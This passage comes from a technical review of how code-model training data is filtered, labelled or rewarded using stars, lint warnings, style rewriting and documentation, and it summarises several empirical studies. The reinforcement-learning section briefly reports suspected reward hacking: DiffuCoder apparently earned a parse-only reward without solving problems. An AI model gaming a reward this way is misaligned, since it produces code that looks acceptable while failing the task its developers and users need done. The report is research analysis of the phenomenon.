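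In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) compared these scores with the vulnerabilities that two public databases listed for packages on npm and PyPI, the main collections of reusable JavaScript and Python code. The individual checks explained between 9 and 12 per cent of the variation in vulnerability counts in three of the four statistical models, and none in the fourth. A higher overall score was associated with more vulnerabilities rather than fewer, by about half a vulnerability per point.

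Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, reexamined the question in 146,951 npm packages and found the reverse. They controlled for each package's downloads, age, size, number of contributors and number of dependencies (the other packages it relies on). They also paired repositories scoring above the median with similar ones scoring below it. Higher scores went with fewer open vulnerabilities in both analyses. They report about 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point, but their model uses the logarithm of the count, so the coefficient would mean a drop of about three quarters.

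Scrutiny could explain part of the disagreement, because a database lists only the flaws that somebody has found and reported. If outsiders find three of the four flaws in a careful, popular project and one of the ten in a careless, obscure one, the careful project will have three times as many reports despite having fewer flaws. The packages in the 2022 study averaged 72 million downloads over twelve months, so many of them had plenty of outsiders looking for flaws, and the analysis did not adjust for popularity. The gap between actual and reported flaws can be very large. Zahan and colleagues cite research that found 1,047 vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, a medical records system with 11 in the public record at the time.

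The earlier sample also left out every package without a reported vulnerability. Out of nearly 960,000 packages with scores, 2,422 remained. An invented case with 1,000 packages in each group shows how this can reverse a result:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| All packages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Packages with at least one report | 100 | 400 |
| Total reports | 300 | 800 |
| Average over all packages | 0.3 | 0.8 |
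| Average over packages with a report | 3 | 2 |

Across all packages, higher scores are associated with fewer reports, but a researcher who saw only the packages with at least one report would conclude the opposite.

The 2022 study also compared a project's current practices with every vulnerability in its history, so a project that introduced code review after a damaging report would have both a high score and a long record of vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams instead counted only the vulnerabilities that were still open when they collected the scores.

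The later study is the better guide, but Scorecard checks whether a project has known, unfixed vulnerabilities, and Zahan and Williams do not describe removing that check from the overall score. Under the weights in the 2022 paper, and leaving out the checks that were most often inconclusive, a project that went from no open vulnerabilities to ten would lose about 1.3 points from its overall score because of this check alone. About 90 per cent of the repositories scored 3.6 or less, so a drop of that size could produce a good part of the association.

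Their vulnerability count also includes flaws in a package's dependencies. A project with faultless code can have a long list of vulnerabilities because it relies on an old version of a library. Those vulnerabilities matter to anyone who installs the package, but a model trained on the project's own files does not learn the library's mistakes from them.

Some of the more detailed results still look like effects of scrutiny or project type. Code review was associated with more known vulnerabilities even after matching, and Zahan and Williams suggest that reviewers uncover flaws that would otherwise stay hidden. Regression linked higher scores with faster replacement of vulnerable dependencies, but matching linked them with slower replacement. Higher scores were associated with faster replacement in large, new, heavily downloaded projects and with slower replacement in small, old ones.

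Neither study tested stars directly, but a comparison of stars with reported bugs would face the same difficulty, because stars attract users, who report bugs. A fair comparison would require searching popular and obscure code equally hard for bugs, for instance by running the same attacks on both. Training experiments avoid this because all models are evaluated on the same tests, whatever data they learned from.

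### Training on starred repositories

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a star filter. They were part of BigCode, an open collaboration that later built StarCoder. After removing near-duplicates and obvious junk, they had 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript. They trained one model on all of it and a second, identical in design, on only the files from repositories with at least five stars. Each model had 1.1 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

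Even a low threshold of five stars cut the data by 69 per cent, to 83 gigabytes. More than 40 per cent of the files came from repositories with no stars. Raising the threshold to ten would have removed only another 5 per cent.

The benchmarks were HumanEval and MBPP, translated into all three languages. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark and language | Pass@1, all data | Pass@1, starred | Pass@100, all data | Pass@100, starred |
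|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Java | 10 | 8 | 35 | 30 |
| HumanEval, JavaScript | 12 | 8 | 33 | 30 |
| HumanEval, Python | 12 | 10 | 36 | 31 |
| MBPP, Java | 23 | 18 | 54 | 49 |
| MBPP, JavaScript | 25 | 19 | 64 | 59 |
| MBPP, Python | 27 | 24 | 67 | 63 |

The filter lowered every score. Ben Allal and colleagues report that pass@100 fell by 3 to 6 points. The proportional loss was larger at pass@1, reaching a third for JavaScript on HumanEval, though rounding makes such figures approximate. All these comparisons involve the same two models, so they are not independent tests. Still, the fall on every measure is notable because the team's other filters changed pass@100 by no more than about 4 points, mostly upwards.

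The team also tested fill-in-the-middle, where a model sees the code before and after a gap and writes the missing part. They hid one line of a working solution and counted how often the model wrote exactly that line.

| Training data | Share of data kept | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 100% | 64% | 61% | 42% |
| Five or more stars | 31% | 54% | 57% | 37% |
| Stricter removal of near-duplicates | 80% | 66% | 57% | 45% |
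| Files with too few or too many comments removed | 80% | 62% | 59% | 44% |
| Files with few characters per token removed | 95% | 67% | 65% | 45% |

The starred model came last or joint last in each language, 4 to 10 points below the model trained on all the data. This test is weaker evidence about correctness than the first one, because the hidden lines came from solutions that an OpenAI Codex model had written, and a different line that did the same job got no credit.

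Although the star filter made the model worse at writing working programs, it seemed to help on one task, writing a docstring for a Python function given its first line. The filtered model scored 18.04 on BLEU, which measures word sequences shared with the human-written docstrings, against 17.67 for the model trained on all the data. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute such differences to the share of Python in the training data, which the filter had raised, so this small gain may have nothing to do with stars themselves.

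### Lower quality, less data or less variety

*OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2024) repeated the experiment with two 1.5-billion-parameter models and the same five-star threshold. The model trained on all the data again did better on the benchmarks, but the model trained on the filtered data had a lower training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

Each model's loss was measured on its own training data, so a lower loss does not show that a model learned more. Popular repositories may contain more uniform code, which is easier to predict, and a model also predicts files better after seeing them several times. A fair comparison would require measuring both models' loss on the same unseen code.

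Huang and colleagues suppose that starred code is of higher quality but less varied. They support the claim about variety with a plot of the two datasets, in which the filter visibly changes how the files are spread, but they don't measure quality separately. When they looked more closely at the filtered data, apparently meaning the files that the filter had removed, they found a good deal of well-structured code with substantial algorithms.

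Ben Allal and colleagues concluded instead that the starred data was worse in quality as well as smaller, because the two models' HumanEval scores separated early in training.

Repetition does not explain the early gap between the two models. Both trained on 118 billion tokens, so the starred model went over each of its files about three times as often, and repeated data gradually loses its value. But repetition cannot hurt before the first pass is over, and the starred model's first pass took up roughly the first quarter of training if a token averages three characters. A gap that opened before then must come from what the files contained. The files could differ in variety as well as quality, and the timing of the gap does not distinguish between those two explanations.

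Another experiment by Huang and colleagues, on Python alone, gives further evidence against sheer volume as the cause. Removing duplicate repositories left 99 billion tokens and removing duplicate files left 33 billion, yet the model trained on the smaller set did much better. So a model of this size can improve after losing two thirds of its data, provided that the lost data was repetition. Ben Allal and colleagues removed near-duplicates before they applied the star filter, so most of the code it discarded appeared nowhere else in the set.

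The mix of programming languages does not explain the result either. Python scores fell even though the filter raised Python's share of the SantaCoder data from 28 to 32 per cent and cut JavaScript's from 31 to 25 per cent.

A change in the mix of tasks is a more promising explanation. Libraries and frameworks made up nearly 60 per cent of the most-starred projects in Borges and Valente's sample, and their files often depend on many other files. HumanEval and MBPP problems require short, standalone functions. Homework, practice exercises and small scripts resemble those problems much more closely but seldom attract stars. Filtering by stars could therefore lower benchmark scores by removing such code, even if starred code were more correct than other code for the same purpose. If so, a benchmark built from large projects might show a smaller loss, or none.

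The pass@k scores fit this explanation. The starred SantaCoder model lost at least as much, in proportion, on the first attempt as over a hundred attempts. That looks more like the result of training on fewer kinds of problem than of learning fewer ways to solve each one, which might have left the first-attempt score intact and lowered the score over a hundred.

On balance, lost variety explains the results better than lost volume or poor code, but neither experiment isolates its effect. A cleaner test would compare a model trained on the starred files with one trained on a random selection of the same size and mix of tasks. If the model trained on starred files were still worse, the quality of those files would be the likely cause. Both experiments also used small models and a single star threshold, so they don't show how filtering by stars would affect a much larger model or how other thresholds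 would perform.

Hasabnis (2022) reached a similar result with a different type of system in *Are Machine Programming Systems using Right Source-Code Measures to Select Code Repositories?* Intel's ControlFlag looks for typographical errors in code by collecting common patterns from repositories with at least 100 stars and treating unusual patterns as possible mistakes. Hasabnis built one version with patterns from 250 C++ repositories above that threshold and another with patterns from 250 below it, then tried both on a Microsoft project. The version built from the more popular repositories did no better.

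The comparison, if anything, favoured stars. Hasabnis had ranked 500 popular repositories by a mixture of measures, including complexity, style errors, security warnings and recent activity, and used the better half. Within those 500, the better half outperformed the worse half on the same project, so the mixture provided some information that the star threshold didn't.

Hasabnis calls the work preliminary, and the main test involved a single project. The test counted the patterns in that project that the system had not seen before, so a threshold that narrows the range of code would do badly on it, however good the remaining code was.

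### Star counts as labels

BigCode later used stars as control tokens in StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model. It put up to three labels before each file's code: the repository's name, the file's name and the star count. Each label was included independently with a probability of one in five. BigCode grouped star counts into five buckets (0, 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and above 1,000) to keep the model from relying too heavily on exact numbers.

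A file name such as `test_parser.py` indicates a lot about what the code should do, whereas a star count reflects the project's audience. When the repository's name is also present, the count may add very little, because the model can predict from a famous project's name that it has many stars. About 13 per cent of files (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) had the star count as their only label, and the model could learn most about what stars imply from these files.

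By the reweighting formula, asking for more than 1,000 stars makes correct code more likely only if very popular projects solve the user's task more reliably than other projects. Few beginners' exercises have that many stars, so putting the top label in front of one creates a combination that is rare in the training data. The model's response may then depend more on extrapolation than on any real link between stars and quality.

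The filter experiments do not settle whether the label helps. If the models trained on starred code did worse because their data lacked variety, labeling should avoid that harm because it discards no data. If starred code is worse for the benchmark tasks, prompting with a high-star label should lower the pass rate, and prompting with the zero-star label might even raise it. Running one model on the same problems with the top label, the bottom label and no label would easily distinguish these explanations. StarCoder's ordinary benchmark scores cannot replace this test, because the rival models also differ from it in size and training data.

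Duplicate files make any star label less precise. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75 per cent of the files they collected were exact copies of others. The same file can appear in a repository with 50,000 stars and in hundreds of personal copies with none, so its label depends on which copy the dataset's developer keeps.

OpenCoder rejected filtering by stars, but when its pipeline finds exact or near-duplicate code, it keeps the copy with the most stars and the latest commit. Which copy it keeps could affect what the model learns from the code only when the copies differ, since one version may include a fix that another lacks. The more popular version seems more likely to be maintained. Near-duplicates also do almost the same job, so comparing their stars avoids most of the differences in topic and audience that distort star counts across GitHub, and a wrong choice does little harm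 to the training set.

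## Lint warnings and coding-style rules

A linter reads the code itself, so it can rate each file, function or line separately, while a star count covers a whole repository. Linting also takes little compute. It doesn't run the program or need tests, so a developer can apply it to millions of files. But linters combine very different kinds of rules, so the meaning of a clean result depends largely on which rules the developer switches on.

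### Layout, suspicious patterns and security flaws

Layout rules cover how code looks, such as its indentation, line length and spacing around operators. Many of PEP 8's rules are layout rules, and a program called pycodestyle counts violations of them.

Other rules search for suspicious patterns, meaning constructions that the language allows but that are often mistakes. The function below should remove closed accounts from a list:

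```python
def remove_closed(accounts):
    for account in accounts:
        if account.status is "closed":
            accounts.remove(account)
```

The layout follows PEP 8, but the function has two errors. In Python, `is` tests whether two strings are the same object in memory, not whether they contain the same characters, so the comparison can fail for an account that is closed. Removing an item from a list while looping over it also makes Python skip the next item, so if two closed accounts are adjacent, the second one stays in the list. A linter with the right rules catches both errors, but not the one in the tidy median function, because that function contains no suspicious construction.

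Security rules also check for patterns, specifically known weaknesses such as an outdated hashing algorithm or a database query built from user input.

The mix of rules varies widely between tools. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, checked 4.4 million functions against 686 Python rules from the static analyser Semgrep, of which 582 concerned security and only 37 correctness. They found at least one problem in 4.98 per cent of the functions. Siddiq and colleagues had earlier run the linter Pylint on three other datasets and found problems in 39 to 97 per cent of functions. Improta and colleagues attribute the gap to the tools, because Pylint's most frequent warnings concerned indentation and long lines, which they had already removed from their own data with a formatter. A filter for "lint-clean" code could therefore keep nearly all of a dataset or almost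 none of it, depending on the tool.

### Warnings and recorded faults

If warnings identify faulty code, code with warnings should need more bug fixes. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults* (Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi, 2019) tested this on 33 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation, using the static analyser SonarQube. SonarQube sorts its rules into three types: "Bugs" are errors that should soon cause a fault, "Code Smells" make code harder to read and change, and "Vulnerabilities" are security flaws.

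The researchers analysed a snapshot of each project every 180 days. The 726 snapshots contained 200,893 classes, the units that make up a Java program, and about half of the classes had at least one warning. Apache developers cite the bug report when they record a fix, so an algorithm could find the fixes and trace the repaired lines back to the change that introduced the fault. The projects had about 27,000 faults in total. For each class, the researchers counted the fixes that touched it between snapshots and divided that number by the class's length.

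They compared the groups using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random class from the first group has a higher fault rate than a random class from the second, minus the chance of the reverse. It is 0 when neither group tends to have higher fault rates, and 1 or −1 when every class in one group has a higher rate than every class in the other.

| Classes with warnings | Size of the difference from clean classes |
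|---|---|
| Any warning | 0.005 |
| 17 or more warnings | 0.036 |
| A "Bug" warning | 0.004 |
| A "Code Smell" warning | 0.005 |
| A "Vulnerability" warning | 0.022 |
| A warning of the highest severity | 0.066 |

Classes with warnings had slightly more faults in every row, but any value below 0.1 is conventionally considered negligible. The "Bug" warnings, which should have predicted faults best, had the smallest difference of the three types.

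Lenarduzzi and colleagues conclude that clean and flagged classes do not differ in how prone they are to faults. That is slightly stronger than their measure, Cliff's delta, supports. Most classes needed no fix in a given six months, and delta treats two fault-free classes as a tie. If 1 per cent of clean classes and 2 per cent of flagged classes needed a fix, the flagged classes would have twice the risk, but delta would be only about 0.01. Three projects also supplied 81 per cent of the faults, so the pooled result may not describe the other thirty well. For selecting training data, though, the absolute difference matters most. Keeping only the clean classes would discard half the code and hardly change the share of classes with faults.

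Of the 36 "Bug" rules that the projects broke, at most one was associated with more faults. Two "Code Smell" rules had a noticeable link to faults, and one of them concerns where the closing curly brace goes. A brace's position on its line cannot make a Java program produce a wrong result. The link may reflect the habits of one project or programmer, or it may have appeared by chance among the 173 rules.

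Apache projects are mature and go through strict review, which could explain why the "Bug" warnings did so badly. Developers may already have fixed the problems that caused failures, leaving mostly harmless warnings. The same warnings could be more informative in the unreviewed code that makes up much of GitHub.

Two other studies found a stronger link. Falessi and colleagues, whose work Lenarduzzi and colleagues describe, estimated that 20 per cent of the faults in one industrial project were avoidable. They trained four kinds of statistical model to predict faulty classes from 106 SonarQube rules and 16 other measures, removed the rule violations from the code by hand, and ran the predictions again. The estimate is valid only if removing the violations also removes the faults. If hurried work causes both, the models will predict fewer faults in the edited code even if all the faults remain.

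Lomio, Moreschini and Lenarduzzi (2021), in *Fault Prediction based on Software Metrics and SonarQube Rules*, tried to predict which code changes had introduced faults, using 77,932 changes to 33 Java projects and 1.9 million rule violations. In the earlier study they built on, the best models ranked a faulty change above a harmless one about 80 per cent of the time. Large changes probably break more rules and introduce more faults, so a model might predict faults from unrelated warnings. But models that used SonarQube's software metrics, such as length and complexity, predicted faults poorly, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

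Fourteen of the 174 rules each carried more than 1 per cent of the predictive importance, and together they carried 30 per cent. The other 160 rules carried the remaining 70 per cent, so no short list of rules accounts for most of the importance. Lomio and colleagues call the importance of those 160 rules negligible, which may be true of each rule on its own.

These results are compatible with the near-zero differences in the Apache classes. A statistical model can give dozens of rules different weights, whereas dividing code into clean and flagged puts a misplaced brace in the same category as a probable crash. Most training pipelines use something close to this cruder division, either setting a threshold on a total score or rejecting code with any warning.

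### The PEP 8 experiment

The experiment by Korbak and colleagues on Python style is the most direct test of training on a layout signal, because pycodestyle, the tool they used for scoring, measures little besides layout. They trained small models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 1.5 million Python files containing 3.32 billion tokens, about the right amount of data for models of this size according to earlier research. They scored each line by its number of pycodestyle violations per character.

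One model learned in the ordinary way and ignored the score. The others used it in five different ways:

- Filtering dropped files that averaged more than about 2.4 violations per 1,000 characters.
- Conditional training put a "good" marker before every line without violations and a "bad" marker before every other line, except for a random 1 per cent of lines that got no marker.
- Two weighting schemes made lines with better scores count for more.
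- Unlikelihood training made the tokens in bad lines less probable instead of more.

To measure style, the researchers had each model write 4,096 short samples without a prompt. The conditional model began from the "good" marker, and the software blocked the "bad" one. All five methods reduced violations. Filtering reduced them most, followed by conditional training, and the rate for both was still falling when training ended. The weighting schemes and unlikelihood training helped only slightly. Models that trained normally at first and used the markers only for the last part of training had more violations in the end than the model that used them throughout.

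No method that made the code tidier also made it more correct. On HumanEval, only filtering matched ordinary training, and only when each model had 100 attempts per problem rather than ten. Conditional training did no better than the weighting schemes, and unlikelihood training did worst. Korbak and colleagues plot these scores without stating the figures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Part of the conditional model's loss on HumanEval may come from how the researchers tested it. During training, 99 per cent of lines began with a marker. In the test, the researchers supplied one "good" marker at the start and then blocked both markers, so from the second line onwards the model was continuing a kind of text it had rarely seen. This cannot explain the losses under weighting and unlikelihood training, which used no markers.

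The signal itself also carried little information about correctness. Under the reweighting formula, the "good" marker can favour correct code only if correct lines are free of violations more often than wrong ones, and a wrong line is just as easy to space well. Marking single lines probably made this worse, because even careless programmers write plenty of lines without violations, while a whole file without them suggests a careful author.

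Experiments on a model with 124 million parameters can show that layout is easy to learn and control, and that better layout need not make code more correct. They are a poor guide to how a large model would respond to a style label. A large model may have learned that people who space their code carefully also tend to check edge cases. If so, a style label could prompt it to do both. The label can elicit little skill from a small model that seldom writes a working function.

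### Removing flagged code from the training data

Improta and colleagues formatted all the code before their main experiment, so differences in layout did not affect it. They also deleted inline comments and left out test functions. Their training set contained 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of source code, each with a description taken from its docstring. Semgrep flagged 219,723 of the functions and found syntax errors in another 37,253.

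The researchers then trained two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, further: one on the full set and the other on the set without the flagged and broken functions. The cleaning removed less than 6 per cent of the data. Each copy then generated 551,641 functions from the same descriptions.

| Result | Full training set | Cleaned training set |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a Semgrep warning | 5.85% | 2.16% |
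| Functions with a syntax error | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 51% | 50% |

Warnings fell by almost two thirds, while correctness on HumanEval changed by only one or two problems out of 164, which is not statistically significant.

Correctness was unlikely to change, because only about 6 per cent of the flagged functions, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the training set, broke a correctness rule. The drop in warnings is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used Semgrep both to clean the data and to judge the results. They checked 400 warnings by hand and confirmed 97.75 per cent of them, so false alarms are not a serious concern. But this check could not reveal flaws that Semgrep missed, and the model trained on the cleaned data may have produced as many of those as before.

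The drop also varied by type of warning. The approximate counts below follow from the totals and percentages in the paper.

| Type of warning | Full training set | Cleaned training set | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | 75% |
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | 71% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | 45% |
| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | 32% |

Cleaning helped least with the two types that matter most for working, safe code. This may be because many best-practice warnings concern fixed patterns, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding, which a model can easily stop producing once examples are removed from its training data. Correctness errors may depend more on what each function has to do, which would make them harder to remove this way.

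Even the drop in security warnings is hard to interpret. In one example, the prompt asked for a function that hashes a vehicle's listing number, turning it into a fixed-length code. The model trained on the full set used MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can defeat, and the one trained on the cleaned set used the stronger SHA-256. Both functions did what the prompt asked. MD5 is dangerous if security depends on the hash, but mostly harmless if the hash is just a label in a table. Semgrep reports it either way, so the number of warnings can fall by more than the number of weaknesses an attacker could use.

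In a larger experiment, correctness did rise slightly after lint filtering. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, built a Python dataset called SwallowCode and tested each step of its preparation separately. For each test, they trained Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, on about 50 billion more tokens. Python code made up 16 per cent of these, and only the code differed between runs.

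The first step removed files with syntax errors, 9.7 per cent of the 41 million in the original set. The second removed another 34.3 per cent, the files that scored below 7 out of 10 on Pylint after a deduction for excessive comments. This second step raised pass@1 by a little more than one point on both HumanEval and HumanEval+, a version with many more tests per problem.

A one-point gain on HumanEval is fewer than two problems, so it could easily be chance. If the gain is real, Pylint may not account for all of it, because the deduction for comments also affected which files were kept. Still, discarding a third of the files did no visible harm, whereas the five-star filter in the SantaCoder experiment lowered every pass@k score. A lint filter scores each file separately, so it can keep a tidy homework exercise that nobody has starred. Fujii and colleagues also had enough code left that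 no run repeated a file.

### Rewriting code to a style guide

Developers can also repair untidy files instead of discarding them. Fujii and colleagues had a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, rewrite every remaining file to follow Google's Python style guide. Training on the rewritten files raised HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores by another 7 to 9 points, several times the gain from the Pylint filter. Filtering the files before rewriting them added only 0.4 to 2.1 points over rewriting alone.

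Correctness rose along with cleanliness here, but layout is unlikely to explain the improvement. The rewriting also added docstrings, type annotations, error handling and clearer names, and split long functions into smaller ones. The model that did the rewriting was almost nine times the size of the one being trained, and it may have corrected mistakes. The new docstrings also made the files look more like HumanEval's problems. Running a formatter over the same files would isolate the effect of layout, since a formatter changes nothing else.

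Style rewriting lowered scores on a second benchmark, MBPP, by about 10 points. MBPP's tests call each function by a specific name, and many of those names break the usual naming conventions. Models trained on the rewritten code tended to change them to conventional ones, so the tests could not find the functions.

Style training made the models less correct on the tasks where they changed a required function name, because that name is part of the specification. If the rest of a program calls `findSum` and the model supplies `find_sum`, the program crashes, even if the arithmetic is sound. Fujii and colleagues left MBPP out of their evaluation and argue that these mismatches hide the models' real ability, and the algorithms may have been as good as before.

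The models trained on style-rewritten code also had more serious problems. They imported nonexistent libraries, called undefined functions and used slow algorithms where fast ones were available. To address this, Fujii and colleagues added a second round of rewriting that made each file self-contained and improved its algorithms, which brought another 5 to 6 points. No experiment tested the second round alone, so it is unclear whether the style changes were necessary.

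Other developers have since adopted the recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, found that SwallowCode improved coding scores more than any other ready-made synthetic code dataset considered, but SwallowCode's licence was too restrictive for the developers. They built their own version with the same syntax and lint filters and the same two rounds of rewriting, but used a different model to do the rewriting. This supports the recipe as a whole but doesn't show how much the lint filter contributes.

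### Lint scores as a reward

Filters and labels can make a fault more common only up to a point, while reinforcement learning can keep pushing a score upwards. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried reinforcement learning with Pylint on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write code from left to right, and DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over many passes.

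A model wrote eight or ten solutions to each of 1,438 hard programming problems, and training made it more likely to produce the ones that scored above the average for that problem. The score was the share of tests passed in one version of the experiment and the Pylint rating in another. A KL penalty discouraged each model from drifting away from a reference copy, but the researchers moved the reference towards the trained model every 64 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without limiting how far it could go.

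The table gives the average change in pass@1 across the four models, in percentage points. MBPP+ adds tests to MBPP, as HumanEval+ does to HumanEval, and LiveCodeBench has more recent problems.

| Benchmark | Pylint as reward | Tests as reward |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| HumanEval+ | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| MBPP | +2.5 | +1.8 |
| MBPP+ | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | +1.1 | +0.3 |

The Pylint reward raised every model's MBPP score, but most of the average gain disappeared on MBPP+, which adds more tests. The gain from the test reward mostly remained. On HumanEval, the extra tests turned a small average gain from Pylint into a small loss. Extra tests mostly try unusual inputs, so the models may have improved only on ordinary cases. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from four models with one run each.

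Ouyang and colleagues call Pylint a strong alternative to running tests, because it gave better results in three of the four models and cut training time by up to half in the left-to-right ones. Those comparisons somewhat overstate its advantage. For Seed-Coder, scores under the two rewards never differed by more than 0.6 points. For the diffusion models, the test reward lowered HumanEval scores, by 6.1 points in DiffuCoder's case, so Pylint was compared there with a reward that wasn't working properly.

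Qwen2.5-Coder had the highest HumanEval score at the start, but training with the Pylint reward lowered it from 88.4 to 85.4 per cent, and lowered the HumanEval+ score from 84.1 to 78.7 per cent. The test reward raised both scores. The drop under the Pylint reward was larger when the training problems were harder. The model still scored 88.4 per cent on HumanEval after training on easy problems, and 87.2 per cent after problems of medium difficulty. The researchers suggest that tidy solutions to hard problems are more often wrong, which makes the Pylint rating a worse guide to correctness. However, DiffuCoder, the only other model they tested at all three levels, had no such decline.

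An even simpler reward did the most harm. It gave full marks to any code that Python could parse, so a program that only printed one word would score as well as a correct solution. The two left-to-right models changed little, but DiffuCoder's HumanEval score dropped from 65.2 to 49.4 per cent, and it got worse on every other benchmark. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without solving the problem.

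Combining a lint score with a test score does not reliably solve the problem either. Adding Pylint to a reward that already included tests and two basic format checks lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's scores on three of the five benchmarks and left the other two about the same. DiffuCoder improved on four, but stayed below its original HumanEval score.

A sum of scores also lets one part make up for another. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), tests count for 0.6 of the reward and the absence of warnings from Bandit, a security linter for Python, counts for 0.4. If the first part is the share of tests passed, a program that passes half its tests without a warning earns 0.7, more than the 0.6 earned by one that passes all of them but has the worst possible security score. In the pilot evaluation, none of the generated programs triggered a Bandit warning, so they all received the full 0.4 and the security score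 could not distinguish between the models. The lack of warnings could mean that the code was secure or that its weaknesses were ones Bandit doesn't look for, and code that does nothing would also get the full 0.4.

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing rewards for code generation on execution whenever tests are available. It also recommends using learned preferences only for secondary goals and, where possible, counting them only when the code works. The same rule would suit lint. If only programs that pass every test could earn a bonus for cleanliness, the bonus would help rank working solutions but could never place a failing program above a working one.

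## Comments, documentation and readable names

A linter can check that a function has a docstring, but not that the docstring is accurate. Unlike layout, comments and names carry information about what the code is for, and a model trains on that information along with the code. Developers can either use documentation as a quality signal to select files, or write documentation for files that lack it. Selecting documented files has had small effects on correctness, while adding documentation has sometimes had large ones.

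### Why documentation could point either way

It is reasonable to expect documented code to be more correct. An author who explains a function has presumably thought about what it should do, and may notice while writing the explanation that the code does something else. A docstring also gives reviewers a small specification to check the code against.

Programmers mostly comment on difficult code, such as workarounds, special cases and complicated loops, so comments may be densest where mistakes are most likely. Programmers also sometimes write a comment instead of fixing the code. The programming author Martin Fowler called well-written comments a possible "deodorant" for code smells, and a well-known textbook by Brian Kernighan and Rob Pike advises programmers to rewrite bad code instead of annotating it.

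### Commented methods and bug fixes

Studies of Java methods (functions that belong to a class) support the second account. *Lines of Comments as a Noteworthy Metric for Analyzing Fault-Proneness in Methods* (Aman, Amasaki and colleagues, 2015) used each method's size and complexity to estimate how many comment lines it should have. Methods with more comment lines than estimated were 1.6 to 2.8 times as likely to be faulty as the others.

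A follow-up by Aman, Amasaki and colleagues, *Local Variables with Compound Names and Comments*, also looked at names. The researchers sampled 400 methods from each of nine open-source projects and kept the 1,872 whose longest-lived local variable was in use for 4 to 19 lines, which removed the very short and very long methods. They recorded whether the first version of each method had comments in the body, and whether a later commit described as a bug fix changed the method. The last row of the table pools their counts.

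| Name of the longest-lived variable | Methods later fixed, no comments | Methods later fixed, with comments |
|---|---|---|
| One word, up to four letters | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| One word, longer | 16.5% | 17.7% |
| Compound, such as `numberOfItems` | 21.1% | 25.2% |
| All methods | 17.0% | 20.9% |

Commented methods needed more fixes in every row. The overall gap of about four points is only borderline statistically significant, so the evidence against comments is weaker here than in the 2015 study. The pattern for names is clearer. Of the methods with a compound name, 22.5 per cent needed a fix, compared with 15.8 per cent of the rest.

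Aman and colleagues suggest that long names and comments don't cause faults, but that a programmer who feels the need for either is probably dealing with complicated code. In that case difficulty is a confounder, which limits what a model's developer can conclude from the studies. The reweighting formula compares different answers to the same task, whereas these studies compare methods that do different jobs. Comments could be more common in methods that do harder jobs and also, among several solutions to one job, more common in the careful ones. The studies do undermine the hope that filtering a whole collection for comments and descriptive names would select the methods with the fewest faults.

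### Readability scores

Readability scores depend less on documentation than one might expect. In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer (2010) asked 120 students to rate 100 short Java snippets from 1 to 5, then built an automatic score from simple features of the text. The score's rank correlation with the average rating was 0.71, compared with 0.55 for a typical student. Blank lines influenced the ratings more than comments did.

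Buse and Weimer found that, across 2.2 million lines of code, less readable code had more warnings from a static analyser and more changes developers had recorded as bug fixes. The link with recorded fixes was stronger. They also followed five programs through ten releases each. Defect rates stayed level in programs whose readability stayed level, and rose in the one program whose readability fell sharply. But one program is weak evidence, and a rushed rewrite could have caused both changes.

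The students rated how easy a snippet looked, without having to show that they understood it. Understanding is harder to predict. In 444 trials in which 63 developers had to work out what snippets did, none of 121 metrics, including several for documentation, captured how well they understood the code. A reanalysis of the same data found that some features, including documentation, had small but significant correlations with understanding. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, say such metrics often correlate poorly with comprehension, and argue that noise in the human measurements also holds back models trained to predict it. A readability score may therefore help modestly in predicting faults but be a poor measure of whether anyone can follow the code.

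### Comments that no longer match the code

A comment can also be accurate when written and false a year later, because nothing crashes when it goes out of date. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, Wen, Nagy and colleagues traced 3.3 million commits in 1,500 popular Java projects and found that only 13 to 20 per cent of code changes came with a change to the comments on the same method or class. The researchers point out that many code changes need no new comment, so the rest did not necessarily leave an error behind.

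In a project called bitcoinj, a developer corrected a misspelt setting that had stopped connection timeouts from working, but left the misspelling in a usage example inside a comment. A model trained on that version of the file would learn from both spellings, one of which doesn't work. Popularity doesn't prevent such errors. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) examined the README files and wiki pages of more than 3,000 GitHub projects and found that 28.9 per cent of the most popular projects had at least one outdated reference to their own code. Such references typically lasted for years.

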